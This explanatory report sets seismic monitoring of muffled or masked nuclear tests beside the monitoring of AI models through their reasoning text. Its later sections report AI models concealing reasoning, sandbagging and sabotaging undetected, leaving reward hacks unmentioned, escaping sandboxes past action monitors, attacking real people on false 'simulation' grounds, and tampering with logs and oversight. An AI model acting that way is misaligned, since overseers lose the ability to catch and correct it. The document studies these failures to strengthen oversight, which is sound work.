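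In 1988 seismologists were arguing about how small an explosion they could distinguish from an earthquake. Most agreed that stations inside the Soviet Union would allow identification down to at least magnitude 3.5. Many thought 3.0 was realistic, and advocates of high-frequency recording wanted to go well below that. Early attempts to separate small Nevada tests from earthquakes at high frequencies had given some discouraging results. Some researchers blamed the instruments or the rock of the western United States, while others saw a basic limit of the method. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences reported that seismologists had shown they could use regional waves to tell explosions from earthquakes down to magnitude 3 in many places.

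More recent work shows that the limit depends heavily on the number of stations. *Seismic discrimination of controlled explosions and earthquakes*, a study near the volcano Mount St. Helens in the United States, used P/S ratios at about 10 to 18 hertz. With 16 or more stations, the method recognised at least 98 percent of explosions and wrongly flagged at most 6.3 percent of earthquakes. It did worse with fewer stations, especially four or fewer. Even with 16 or more, the method would be hard to use on its own over a large country, because wrongly flagging 6.3 percent of the 4,000 earthquakes in the last row of the table would produce about 250 false alarms a year.

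Combining discriminants can help. Schmandt, Holt and Koper found that comparing two other magnitudes, one based on the strength of the shaking and one on its duration, complements the P/S ratio for events between about magnitude 0.5 and 4. An American experiment in the 1980s combined many measurements and separated every explosion from every earthquake, but only among events for which researchers had both mb and Ms. This excluded events whose surface waves were too weak to measure, which are the ones an evader would try to produce.

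Chemical explosions remain a problem even if the monitor can recognise every earthquake. At magnitude 2, which corresponds to a few tons of explosive, the Office of Technology Assessment expected a monitor of the Soviet Union to face 1,000 to 10,000 chemical explosions a year. Spreading a blast over many charges makes it easier to recognise as mining, but a single deeply buried charge produces the same seismic waves as a small nuclear test. P/S ratios cannot tell these two apart, because both are explosions.

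To find the lowest magnitude at which the discriminants work, seismologists would need recordings of many explosions of known size, depth and position, between about magnitude 2 and 4, in different kinds of rock in the regions that worry governments. They would also need recordings of nearby earthquakes from the same stations. They could then measure miss rates and false alarm rates for each range of magnitude and number of stations. Existing recordings of nuclear tests aren't enough, because countries carried out most of their tests at a few sites, and many newer stations have never recorded one. Chemical explosions can provide some of the missing data, but Bowers and Selby caution that small experiments do not accurately reproduce the effects of gravity on a larger explosion, including how the ground above it lifts and falls back.

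## How much a muffled or masked test hides: predictions and measurements

A muffled test sends out the same kind of waves as any other explosion, but weaker, so its chance of escaping a monitor depends on how much weaker they are. Seismologists express this as the decoupling factor, which is the amplitude of the waves an explosion would produce if packed tightly into the rock, divided by the amplitude it produces in a cavity. A decoupling factor of F lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ F, so a factor of 10 lowers it by one unit, 70 by about 1.85 and 300 by about 2.5.

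Much of the energy of an explosion packed in rock goes into melting and crushing the rock around it, and the waves that reach distant stations start at the outer edge of this damaged zone. Murphy and Barker (1995), who compare muffled nuclear and chemical explosions, explain muffling by how quickly a strong shock fades. In their simple model, its pressure falls with the cube of distance in air but only with the square in rock. A shock that first crosses the air in a cavity is therefore weaker when it reaches the rock, so it damages less rock and produces weaker waves. If the rock springs back everywhere, the explosion is fully decoupled. It still makes waves, and in theory a bigger cavity would not weaken them further.

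### The first predictions

Latter's 1959 theory predicted that muffling an explosion could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. In March of that year, a US government panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner expected a factor of about 10, depending on the rock. A 10-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would normally register at magnitude 5.2. Berkner's factor would reduce that to 4.2, which today's network would detect easily, and Latter's would reduce it to 2.7.

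According to Sykes, Teller and Latter told Congress in 1960 that heat-absorbing material such as carbon could raise the factor to 2,000. Very small nuclear explosions in Nevada later showed no such gain.

The first substantial American test of the theory was Project Cowboy, a series of chemical explosions in a Louisiana salt mine in the winter of 1959–60. Researchers fired charges of up to a ton in cavities and compared the waves with those from charges of the same size packed into the salt. The theory predicted that the cavities would weaken the waves by a factor of 130, and the best-muffled shots produced waves more than 100 times weaker than those from the packed charges. Richards and Zavales conclude that Cowboy generally supported Latter's idea, though with a factor below 300.

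The Cowboy experiments showed that muffling works, but they are a poor guide to how well it would work for a nuclear test. Their chemical charges were at least a thousand times smaller than a one-kiloton explosion. A nuclear device also concentrates its energy in a far smaller space than a chemical charge does, and the National Academies say nobody is sure how to convert a muffling factor measured with chemical explosives into one for a nuclear device.

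### Sterling

The United States carried out the first muffled nuclear test, Sterling, on 3 December 1966. It set off 0.38 kilotons in a Mississippi salt dome, inside the cavity left by Salmon, a packed explosion of 5.3 kilotons. *Project Sterling. Project manager's report* lists the test's aims, which included finding out how the decoupling factor varies with frequency and how accurate the calculations were.

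Researchers measured the decoupling factor by comparing Sterling's signals with Salmon's. They also had recordings of a chemical charge of about two tons in the same dome, according to *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967). Using one dome removed most of the uncertainty about rock and wave paths, but they still had to correct for yield, because Salmon was 14 times as powerful as Sterling and would have made stronger waves even without decoupling. If the amplitude of slow waves is proportional to yield, a decoupling factor of 72 means Salmon's slow waves were about 1,000 times (14 × 72) as strong as Sterling's.

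Researchers calculated a decoupling factor of 72, give or take 8, for Sterling. Just before the test, a computer model predicted about 125. Sterling's magnitude therefore dropped by about 1.86 units instead of the predicted 2.1, and its signal at a distant station resembled that of a packed explosion of about 5 tons. The National Academies give Sterling's result, usually rounded to 70, as the highest decoupling factor documented, and it has dominated the argument over decoupling since the test.

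### Azgir

The Soviet Union carried out a much larger muffled test on 29 March 1976 at Azgir, in Kazakhstan. It set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity created by a packed 64-kiloton explosion in December 1971. The 1976 explosion was too powerful for the cavity, so it was only partially decoupled.

The measured factor can be roughly calculated from the magnitudes and yields of the two explosions. The 1971 explosion had a magnitude of 6.06 and the 1976 explosion 4.06, so the first produced waves with 100 times the amplitude. It also had 6.4 to 8 times the yield. If amplitude is proportional to yield, the cavity accounts for the remaining factor of 12.5 to 15.6. The National Academies give a factor of 12 to 15, a drop of only 1.1 or 1.2 magnitude units, based on Sykes's analysis of recordings from stations 785 to 2,760 km away.

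This answer depends on how magnitude rises with yield. Richards and Zavales give a line for the main Soviet test site in which a tenfold increase in yield adds only 0.75 of a magnitude unit. On that line, the same two magnitudes would imply a factor of 21 to 25. Either answer is well below the factors of 50 to 65 that computer models produced for the conditions at Azgir. Researchers had adjusted these models to reproduce Sterling's factor of 72. Measurements from stations within 110 km of the explosion were also below the models' figures, but they were much less certain.

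| Test | Explosion | Factor from theory or models | Measured factor | Measured drop in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy, 1959–60 | Chemical, up to 1 ton, in salt | 130 | Over 100 at best | Over 2.0 |
| Sterling, 1966 | Nuclear, 380 tons, in salt | 125 | 72 | 1.86 |
| Azgir, 1976 | Nuclear, 8,000–10,000 tons, in salt, partially muffled | 50–65 | 12–15 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Mill Yard, 1985 | Nuclear, about 20 tons, in soft rock | No agreed figure | Uncertain | Uncertain |

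Mill Yard, a tiny American explosion in Nevada, adds little evidence because researchers disagree about how much the cavity muffled it. No country is known to have carried out a muffled nuclear test in hard rock. In chemical explosions in hard rock, from a few pounds to about 10 tons, muffling has reduced the seismic signal by factors of 20 to 40.

At both Sterling and Azgir, the models predicted more muffling than the explosions showed. Two of the modellers, Goldstein and Glenn, wrote in the subtitle of a 1993 paper that simulation is easy but prediction is difficult. The National Academies suspect that cracks and other irregularities in the Earth's crust, along with permanent deformation of the rock, caused part of the error. Researchers usually measure the strength of rock on small laboratory samples, which may not behave like a mass of rock hundreds of metres across.

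### Why muffling weakens at high frequencies

A single decoupling factor describes only the low-frequency waves. An explosion's waves are about equally strong at all low frequencies, but they weaken steeply above a point called the corner frequency. The corner frequency is lower when the waves start from a larger zone of rock. A packed explosion damages a larger zone than a muffled one with the same yield, so its corner frequency is lower.

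Murphy and Barker calculated both curves for a 10-kiloton explosion in salt. The National Academies put the corner frequencies at 2 hertz for the packed explosion and 12.5 hertz for the muffled one. Between these frequencies, the packed explosion's waves weaken as frequency rises while the muffled explosion's do not, so muffling reduces the signal much less. The decoupling factor falls from about 70 at low frequencies, equivalent to 1.85 magnitude units, to about 15 at 10 hertz, equivalent to 1.2 units. For a one-kiloton explosion, both corner frequencies are higher, and the factor falls to 30 at about 15 hertz and 10 at about 25 hertz.

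Sterling's recordings support these calculations. Sykes gives a factor of less than 20 for Sterling at high frequencies. Murphy and Barker used a simple version of the theory to predict Salmon's signal at a station 16 km away from Sterling's signal at the same station. The prediction closely matched the recording of Salmon in size, shape and mix of frequencies.

The original analysis of Sterling put its corner frequency near 10 hertz, a quarter of what the simplest theory predicted. *Sterling revisited* re-examined the records and found that the first analysts had not properly allowed for background noise. The correction matters to monitors because the decoupling factor falls as frequency rises, up to the muffled explosion's corner frequency. If that corner frequency is higher than people thought, muffling becomes less effective over a wider range of frequencies.

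A monitor needs stations fairly close to the test to benefit from this, because high-frequency waves die out faster as they travel. The National Academies give about 1,600 km as the limit for detecting them. In 1966 the United States had few stations that close to places where it suspected the Soviet Union might test. Stations now often record frequencies up to 20 hertz from most of Russia, all of North Korea and the areas around the Chinese and Indian test sites. In regions where rock absorbs high-frequency waves, the monitor has to rely more on low-frequency waves, which muffling weakens most.

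### Seventy kilotons that pass for one

In the US Senate's October 1999 debate on the test-ban treaty, Majority Leader Trent Lott argued that muffling could make a 70-kiloton test look like a 1-kiloton test, which the monitoring system could not detect. Sykes reports that Lott attributed the factor of 70 to Turnbull, then chief scientist of the intelligence agencies' arms-control staff. Another senator made a similar claim about a 60-kiloton test.

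The National Academies call the claim about 70 kilotons "doubly false". The claim assumes that a factor measured at 0.38 kilotons also holds for an explosion 184 times as powerful, which nobody could fully muffle. Even if someone muffled 70 kilotons as well as the Soviet Union muffled its test at Azgir, the explosion would look like one of 5 or 6 kilotons.

The treaty's main seismic network would usually detect a magnitude 3.4 event in Europe, Asia or North Africa. A packed one-kiloton explosion in hard rock makes waves 4 to 11 times as strong, so the idea that one kiloton would go unnoticed is also wrong.

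Lott also went well beyond Turnbull, whose practical limit was 10 kilotons. The evidence much better supports the claim that someone might make a one-kiloton test look like 14 tons. Murphy and Barker estimate that such a test would have a magnitude of 2.2 to 2.6. That is below the main network's usual threshold, although seismologists can detect events that small in some closely watched places. At the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya, for example, they can detect a packed explosion of 5 to 15 tons.

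### Hiding a test among mine blasts

An evader could also leave a test unmuffled and try to hide its signal among those of industrial explosions. According to the National Academies, American mines fire about 30 shots of more than 50 tons every day, and over a month some shots use thousands of tons. In the early 1990s some people worried that mine blasts would overwhelm the monitors.

That did not happen, because mines fire nearly every large blast as a sequence of small charges, typically of less than 100 kg each. The largest sequences can last tens of seconds. In a 1998 survey of the former Soviet Union, cited by the National Academies, Khalturin and colleagues found that this practice typically makes the seismic signal 30 to 100 times weaker than that of a single explosion of the same total size. At a few sites the signal was only about three times weaker, but such blasts were uncommon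 and becoming rarer.

Sequential firing also makes a mine blast poor cover for a nuclear explosion. The blast's strongest waves are only about as strong as those from one of its small units, and the rest of its energy is spread over a longer stretch of the recording. Researchers have tested this by adding the recording of a single explosion to that of a mine blast and applying the usual identification methods. The single explosion stands out unless it is very small. In a 1993 study of this kind, Smith concluded that an explosion would have to be less than 10 percent of the blast's size to stay hidden.

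The National Academies' report gives three inconsistent figures for the practical limit: 10 to 50 tons in the main text, 20 to 60 tons in an appendix, and "a few hundred tons" or less in that appendix's summary. The first two are better supported, because the appendix derives its range from the magnitudes of real blasts. In the treaty organisation's catalogue for 2007 and 2008, only six mining regions worldwide regularly produced events above magnitude 3.5, and the largest event was magnitude 4.0.

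Monitors can also check a suspicious blast against other evidence. Surface explosions make low-frequency sound in the air that deeply buried explosions don't, so comparing the sound with the seismic waves can indicate how much of the energy was released underground. The treaty encourages countries to report blasts of more than 300 tons, and the US Geological Survey has published a list of detected American mine blasts since the late 1990s. The National Academies judged in 2012 that mine masking had become less credible over the previous decade.

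Mine blasts still complicate the search for muffled tests. Murphy and Barker estimate that a fully muffled one-kiloton nuclear explosion shakes the ground about as much as 7 tons of packed chemical explosive, or 70 to 100 tons fired in sequence at a mine. But the estimate for sequential firing relies on three blasts at two mines in the Caucasus, and implies that firing in sequence weakens the signal only 10 to 14 times. If Khalturin's reduction of 30 to 100 times is used instead, a mine blast would need 200 to 700 tons to match the muffled test. That would lower the estimated number of comparable blasts in the United States from perhaps dozens a day to about one.

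### What three nuclear tests can support

Specialists who take muffling more seriously than the National Academies have some good arguments. Murphy and Barker think Sterling was probably not fully decoupled. They point out that simulations which correctly reproduce its decoupling factor of about 70 give factors of 100 to 200 for fully decoupled explosions. At 200, a muffled test's magnitude would be nearly half a unit lower than at 70. The National Academies rely instead on a 1990 re-examination by Denny and Goodman, who concluded that Sterling was nearly fully decoupled and that a larger cavity would not have raised the factor much above 70. Murphy and Barker themselves used 70 in their calculations because the data were limited.

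They are also somewhat unsure of the Azgir test's yield and of how well it was muffled. Its factor may also be low because the earlier explosion had changed the salt. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* considers how hot the explosions left the cavities and how that heat might have affected the strength of their walls. If heat had weakened the salt at Azgir, the low factor there might be a poor estimate for a test in undamaged rock.

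Stevens and colleagues made the bolder argument in 1991 that cavities could greatly muffle even explosions too powerful for them. The Azgir result and some of the Cowboy shots contradict this, and Murphy acknowledged the mismatch in 2009.

The National Academies list William Leith of the US Geological Survey alongside Turnbull as arguing that larger muffled tests are feasible, citing Leith's *Geologic and engineering constraints on the feasibility of clandestine nuclear testing* (2000). They also cite him for the view that such tests in hard rock would be expensive and would take skills that few countries have. Sykes objected that a chart of Leith's, which Turnbull used in talks, appeared to show that muffled tests of up to 15 kilotons were possible in existing underground spaces. From the same data Sykes got about 1.5 kilotons, mainly because he considered whether the spaces could contain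 the explosion.

Both camps accept that muffling is possible, and they convert a factor of 70 into nearly the same magnitudes. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences listed muffling among the evasion methods that "need to be taken seriously". New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* repeats that phrase when discussing the American allegation of a muffled Chinese test in 2020. The two camps disagree mainly about the range from about one to ten kilotons. The National Academies' seismologists think it is not credible that a country could hide a muffled test above about one kiloton, but they rely partly on the other obstacles an evader faces, such as leaking gas. The seismic data alone would not justify so low a limit everywhere.

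The models overestimated the muffling at both Sterling and Azgir. This is only a moderate reason to doubt factors of 100 to 200, because the Azgir test was partially decoupled and so cannot show what full decoupling would achieve at the same yield. It does show that a muffled explosion of several kilotons can be conspicuous. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it, and news reports at the time said that analysts had promptly identified it as a muffled nuclear test. It was easier to identify because the Soviet Union had already set off a much larger explosion in the same place.

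Sykes calculates that a muffled explosion of magnitude 3.0 in salt would have a yield of about 3 kilotons if the factor is 70, but only 0.7 kilotons if it is 20. Given this uncertainty, a monitor that wants to promise it will miss nothing important has to assume the higher factor, while an evader who can't risk being caught has to assume the lower one. This leaves a range of yields that the monitor can't guarantee to detect and the evader can't count on hiding. Better measurements of the factor would narrow this range and help whichever side had been too cautious.

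### The measurement that is missing

The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to set off a fully muffled nuclear explosion of a few kilotons and a packed one of known yield in the same rock, and record both at near and distant stations. The test-ban treaty prohibits this. Except at very small yields, the United States did not consider such experiments important enough to pay for while it could still conduct them.

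Chemical explosions are the practical substitute. The United States set off a kiloton of packed chemical explosive underground in Nevada in 1993, so size alone is not an obstacle. A useful series would pair muffled and packed charges in hard rock and in undamaged salt, increase their size in steps well beyond the 10 tons tried so far in hard rock, and measure the factor at each frequency. A factor that stayed near 70 or rose as the charges grew would support Murphy and Stevens, while a fall towards 10 to 20 even for fully muffled charges would support the National Academies. Modellers should publish their predictions before each shot, because a model adjusted to fit Sterling has already failed at Azgir.

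NNSA (2026), the US nuclear weapons agency, reports a chemical experiment in Nevada on 30 September 2026 that focused on detecting muffled explosions. Some new data are on the way, but researchers would still need to convert the chemical results into nuclear ones. The recordings of Sterling and of the small chemical charge in the same salt dome provide one comparison for that conversion, but there is no such comparison for hard rock.

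## Whether an AI system can hide what its monitor reads

A nuclear tester cannot stop an explosion from pushing the rock outward, so the best seismic discriminants are hard to fake. Many AI monitors rely on something that looks much easier to change, the reasoning text that the watched model itself writes. The case for trusting this text has three premises:

- A model has to write out its working to carry out a hard task.
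- What it writes reflects the computation that leads to its actions.
- It does not shape the text to suit whoever reads it.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and many colleagues argued in their July 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that a model might reveal a harmful plan because it can't work the plan out any other way, or only because it tends to write its thoughts down. The first is a firmer basis for monitoring, since a change in training could remove the tendency, but a model that needs the text would fail at the task without it. Partly for this reason, Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models this way fragile, and they asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

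The early measurements were encouraging. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers proposed a way to score monitors in *Monitoring Monitorability*:

score = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate).

A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that raises alarms at random averages at most 0.25. Monitors that read reasoning text did better than monitors that read only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The score doesn't account for the base rate, so the detector in the earthquake example, with a miss rate of 10 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, would score 0.89 even though nearly all its alarms are false.

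Nine months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-authored the 2025 paper, which recommended that developers report such changes.

### How much a model can do without writing

A standard language model passes each fragment of text through a fixed number of layers of computation. This limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it has to write something down and read it back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes from this, in a brief also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that reading the text works best against harms that need complex reasoning and fails against harms that don't. Whoever runs a monitor therefore needs to know how hard a task must be before the model has to write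 out its reasoning.

The UK's AISI measured this with maths problems that models had to answer without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the December 2026 findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier models solved problems that would take the same student about 6 minutes.

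*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different set of tasks, including puzzles and causal reasoning. It estimates how long a task would take a person if Astra, without written reasoning, gets such tasks right half the time. That time is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the set, but even 8 minutes is longer than the 6 minutes that AISI found for earlier models.

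Neither test measured misbehaviour. A maths problem provides all the information at the start, while an agent working around a company's safeguards has to discover how they work as it goes, and may need to keep notes. The forty-minute maths result could therefore overstate how much hidden planning a model can do. But many harmful acts, such as deleting the wrong records, need little planning.

In November 2026, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that this ability is stronger in models with lower perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. If a model always gave the correct next fragment a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8. Since pretraining aims to make a model better at predicting text, a developer can weaken the case for reading reasoning text just by building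 a better model. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and calls on every leading lab to publish its own figures.

Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also help models reason without text. A looped transformer, for example, passes data through the same layers several times, so it can take more steps before it writes anything. The press has reported that Astra works this way, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety group, wants companies to report regularly how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, and to have outsiders verify the reports.

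### Readable text that misleads

A model can write a lot of reasoning that still misrepresents why it acts. It might decide first and make up a justification afterwards. The words might also help it compute without describing the computation, or carry a message in a hidden code. OpenAI looked for hidden codes in Astra's reasoning and found no evidence of them.

False justifications are a more immediate problem. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The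 researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

A monitor reading this reasoning could mistake the attack for an honest error. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A monitor could follow a similar rule and flag an attack whatever the excuse. It would then rely less on the premise that the text reflects the model's real reasons, but the text would still be useful if it showed what the model was about to do.

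### Control over the text

In March 2026, models appeared to have very little control over their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. Thirteen models followed the instructions about reasoning between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were failing, but still didn't correct it. Telling them that their reasoning was being monitored improved their control only slightly. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

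OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. AISI tested Astra independently in September. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, quoted in The Stack, said AISI too had found that Astra could solve much harder problems without visible reasoning and had more control over what its reasoning contained.

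In its December tests, AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Harmful acts that take a lot of planning are therefore still the easiest to detect in the reasoning, because the model needs to write out its plans and has more chances to reveal them by mistake.

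The trend may be less steep than these results suggest. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because OpenAI's test did not yet exist. If so, at least one model in use exceeded the reassuring maximum of 15.4 percent that OpenAI found among the models it had tested.

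Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that control rose during the reinforcement learning of Astra-class models, and that models that learned from the reasoning of a more controllable model became more controllable. But in OpenAI's March study, a small open model's control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. The effect probably depends on the model and on what the training rewards.

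A model that can control what its monitor reads may never use that ability to hide anything, but training can encourage it to. Google DeepMind examined a small training run, separate from its products, that exposed the reasoning text to training pressure. Cheng quotes the results from the safety report on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. The model's reasoning left 11.2 percent of its reward hacks unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4 percent at the end. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent.

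If those signs rose in line with the hacks, the number of hacks that the model mentioned fell by about 10 percent:

1.26 × (1 − 0.364) / (1 − 0.112) ≈ 0.90.

A count of hacks based only on the reasoning text would have fallen slightly while actual hacking rose by a quarter. In a comparable run without this exposure, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

Developers can apply this kind of pressure by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways, including letting a grader see some of the reasoning. Even if the grader sees only the final answer, training that changes the answer can also change the reasoning, because the same model writes both. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less* found that models taught to adopt a persona in their maths reasoning became harder to monitor, though nobody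 had trained them to conceal anything.

Obeying an instruction about lowercase letters is very different from hiding a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models' control over their reasoning with how well a monitor could read them in six tests. The relationship changed with the type of instruction and the test. Wang and colleagues likewise call control and unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies for how well a model can be monitored. Most of the direct evidence of evasion, including AISI's and much of OpenAI's, comes from models that researchers had told to evade. AISI has not published figures on how often models in everyday use leave things out of their reasoning without being told to.

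### When the monitor sees only actions

A monitor that ignores the reasoning avoids these problems but has less information. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach and do, while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. An unreleased model code-named DERWENT did so in 32 percent. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated series of actions.

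AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. The model refused to try in 64 percent of episodes and escaped undetected in 45 percent of the rest, or about 16 percent of all episodes (0.45 × 0.36). The 16 percent figure is closer to how often this version would do what it was told without being detected. The 45 percent figure is more relevant to a model that has already decided to try, though the rate might have been different in the episodes this model refused.

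The 45 percent is a share of all escape attempts, including failed ones, so it isn't the rate at which the monitor misses successful escapes. Undetected escapes could rise from 15 to 45 percent of attempts because models got better at escaping or because the monitor got worse at catching them. If the monitor always missed 75 percent of successful escapes, the rise would occur when the models' success rate went from 20 to 60 percent. If models always succeeded 60 percent of the time, it would occur when the monitor's miss rate went from 25 to 75 percent. The developer would mainly need a stronger sandbox in the first case and a better monitor in the second.

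### Models that suspect a test

Rock carries waves the same way during a calibration explosion as during a secret nuclear test, but an AI model that recognises an evaluation might behave differently in it. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of episodes whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

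The suspicion was correct, but it does not prove that a model changed its behaviour. To interpret the 96 percent, researchers would also need to know how often the same suspicion appears during ordinary work. If it appears just as often there, it does not help the model distinguish tests from real use.

Suspicion of a test can also make a model behave better or worse. A model might behave better during a suspected test to look good, which would make it seem safer than it is. But Mythos 5 used the idea that its targets were simulated to justify attacking them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

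Researchers usually learn from the reasoning text whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the measurement depends on the same assumptions as the monitor. OpenAI revised its Astra report to stress that it counts only the thoughts about grading and monitoring that the model writes down. If a later model less often mentions being tested, it may be less suspicious, or it may be keeping more of its suspicions out of the text.

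A drop in flags is hard to interpret for a similar reason. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol had. Better behaviour or more missed violations could explain the drop. Misses could explain all of it only if Astra's violations were about half as likely to be flagged as Sol's. That seems unlikely, especially as OpenAI's other tests also found better behaviour, but misses could explain part of the drop. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes the general pattern as models perhaps getting safer while getting harder to monitor.

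### How closely each input depends on the harmful act

An AI system can't do harm without acting, just as an explosion can't happen without pushing outward. But when a harmful command looks like an innocent one, the system's reasoning may contain the only clue to the command's purpose. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in these cases.

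A model has to write out its plan for a harmful act only if the act takes more thought than the model can manage without writing. It can leave a simpler plan out of its reasoning text and carry out the act just as well. Models can already plan many quick acts this way, and the range grows as they learn to do more without text.

Of the three, activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs, are in one way the closest to the action, because the computation that produces the action has to pass through them. But it is hard to tell which patterns indicate harm. A detector trained on examples of dishonest answers may respond to something that merely accompanied dishonesty in those examples, and later training can change the patterns. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of its May 2026 report, lists internal representations that people can interpret among the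 properties future systems may lack.

AISI's summary also lists messages between AI agents as a source of evidence. These have the same weakness as reasoning text if the agents know that a monitor will read them. Redwood Research warns that agents might come to communicate through internal numbers instead of words, and a monitor that reads only text would miss those exchanges.

### Useful monitors, weaker foundations

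For its May report, AISI interviewed experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit groups, who disagreed about how much of this matters. They disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in internal numbers will replace those that reason in text, and whether watching a model's actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. They also disagreed about whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave reveal anything about its real behaviour, and whether a model trained to be open about itself would stay open in use.

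The report nonetheless found that existing methods mostly work well on today's systems, and identified more than twenty ways they could get worse. Its lead author, Jordan Taylor, said that, in Taylor's personal view, oversight was "pretty decent" and AI systems could usually be caught when they deliberately did bad things. Taylor also suspected that overseers were "playing on easy-mode". Seven months later, after testing newer models, Taylor and colleagues wrote that monitorability was in some respects weakening "faster than we anticipated".

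The December results support the experts who worried about hidden reasoning more than those who thought watching actions would be enough. They don't show that monitoring has stopped working, and AISI still considers it useful, particularly where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own logs and to weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR, an outside evaluation group, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. After OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its reasoning monitor, which was not running at the time, would probably have caught them.

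Training can also make models easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The method does not use a monitor during training, so the model does not learn to beat one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, each of which had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that teaching models to reason more briefly need not make them harder to monitor. It did not cover long tasks by agents, because the models the researchers could train were not good enough at them.

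A developer can also pay for monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it takes more computing power to run. Each company may hesitate to accept that cost unless its competitors do too. Davies and Bearman hope that regular disclosure would help, and propose five things to report:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the architecture;
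- how easily people can read the reasoning;
- how well it matches what the model really computes;
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor;
- how much reading the reasoning adds to watching actions alone.

Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published information on all five items, but each has covered only some. OpenAI's openness about Astra drew a lot of criticism, but the company released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

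## Whether a detector's test score holds for cases it has never seen

A detector's error rates on labelled cases kept out of its training are a good forecast only if later cases resemble those test cases. When researchers have moved detectors to a new region or sensor, the scores have usually dropped, sometimes by a lot. An adaptive evader deliberately tries to produce cases that the tests did not cover. Seismologists have almost no real examples of such cases, so they can't measure how far a score would fall.

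### How a neural network learns to recognise explosions

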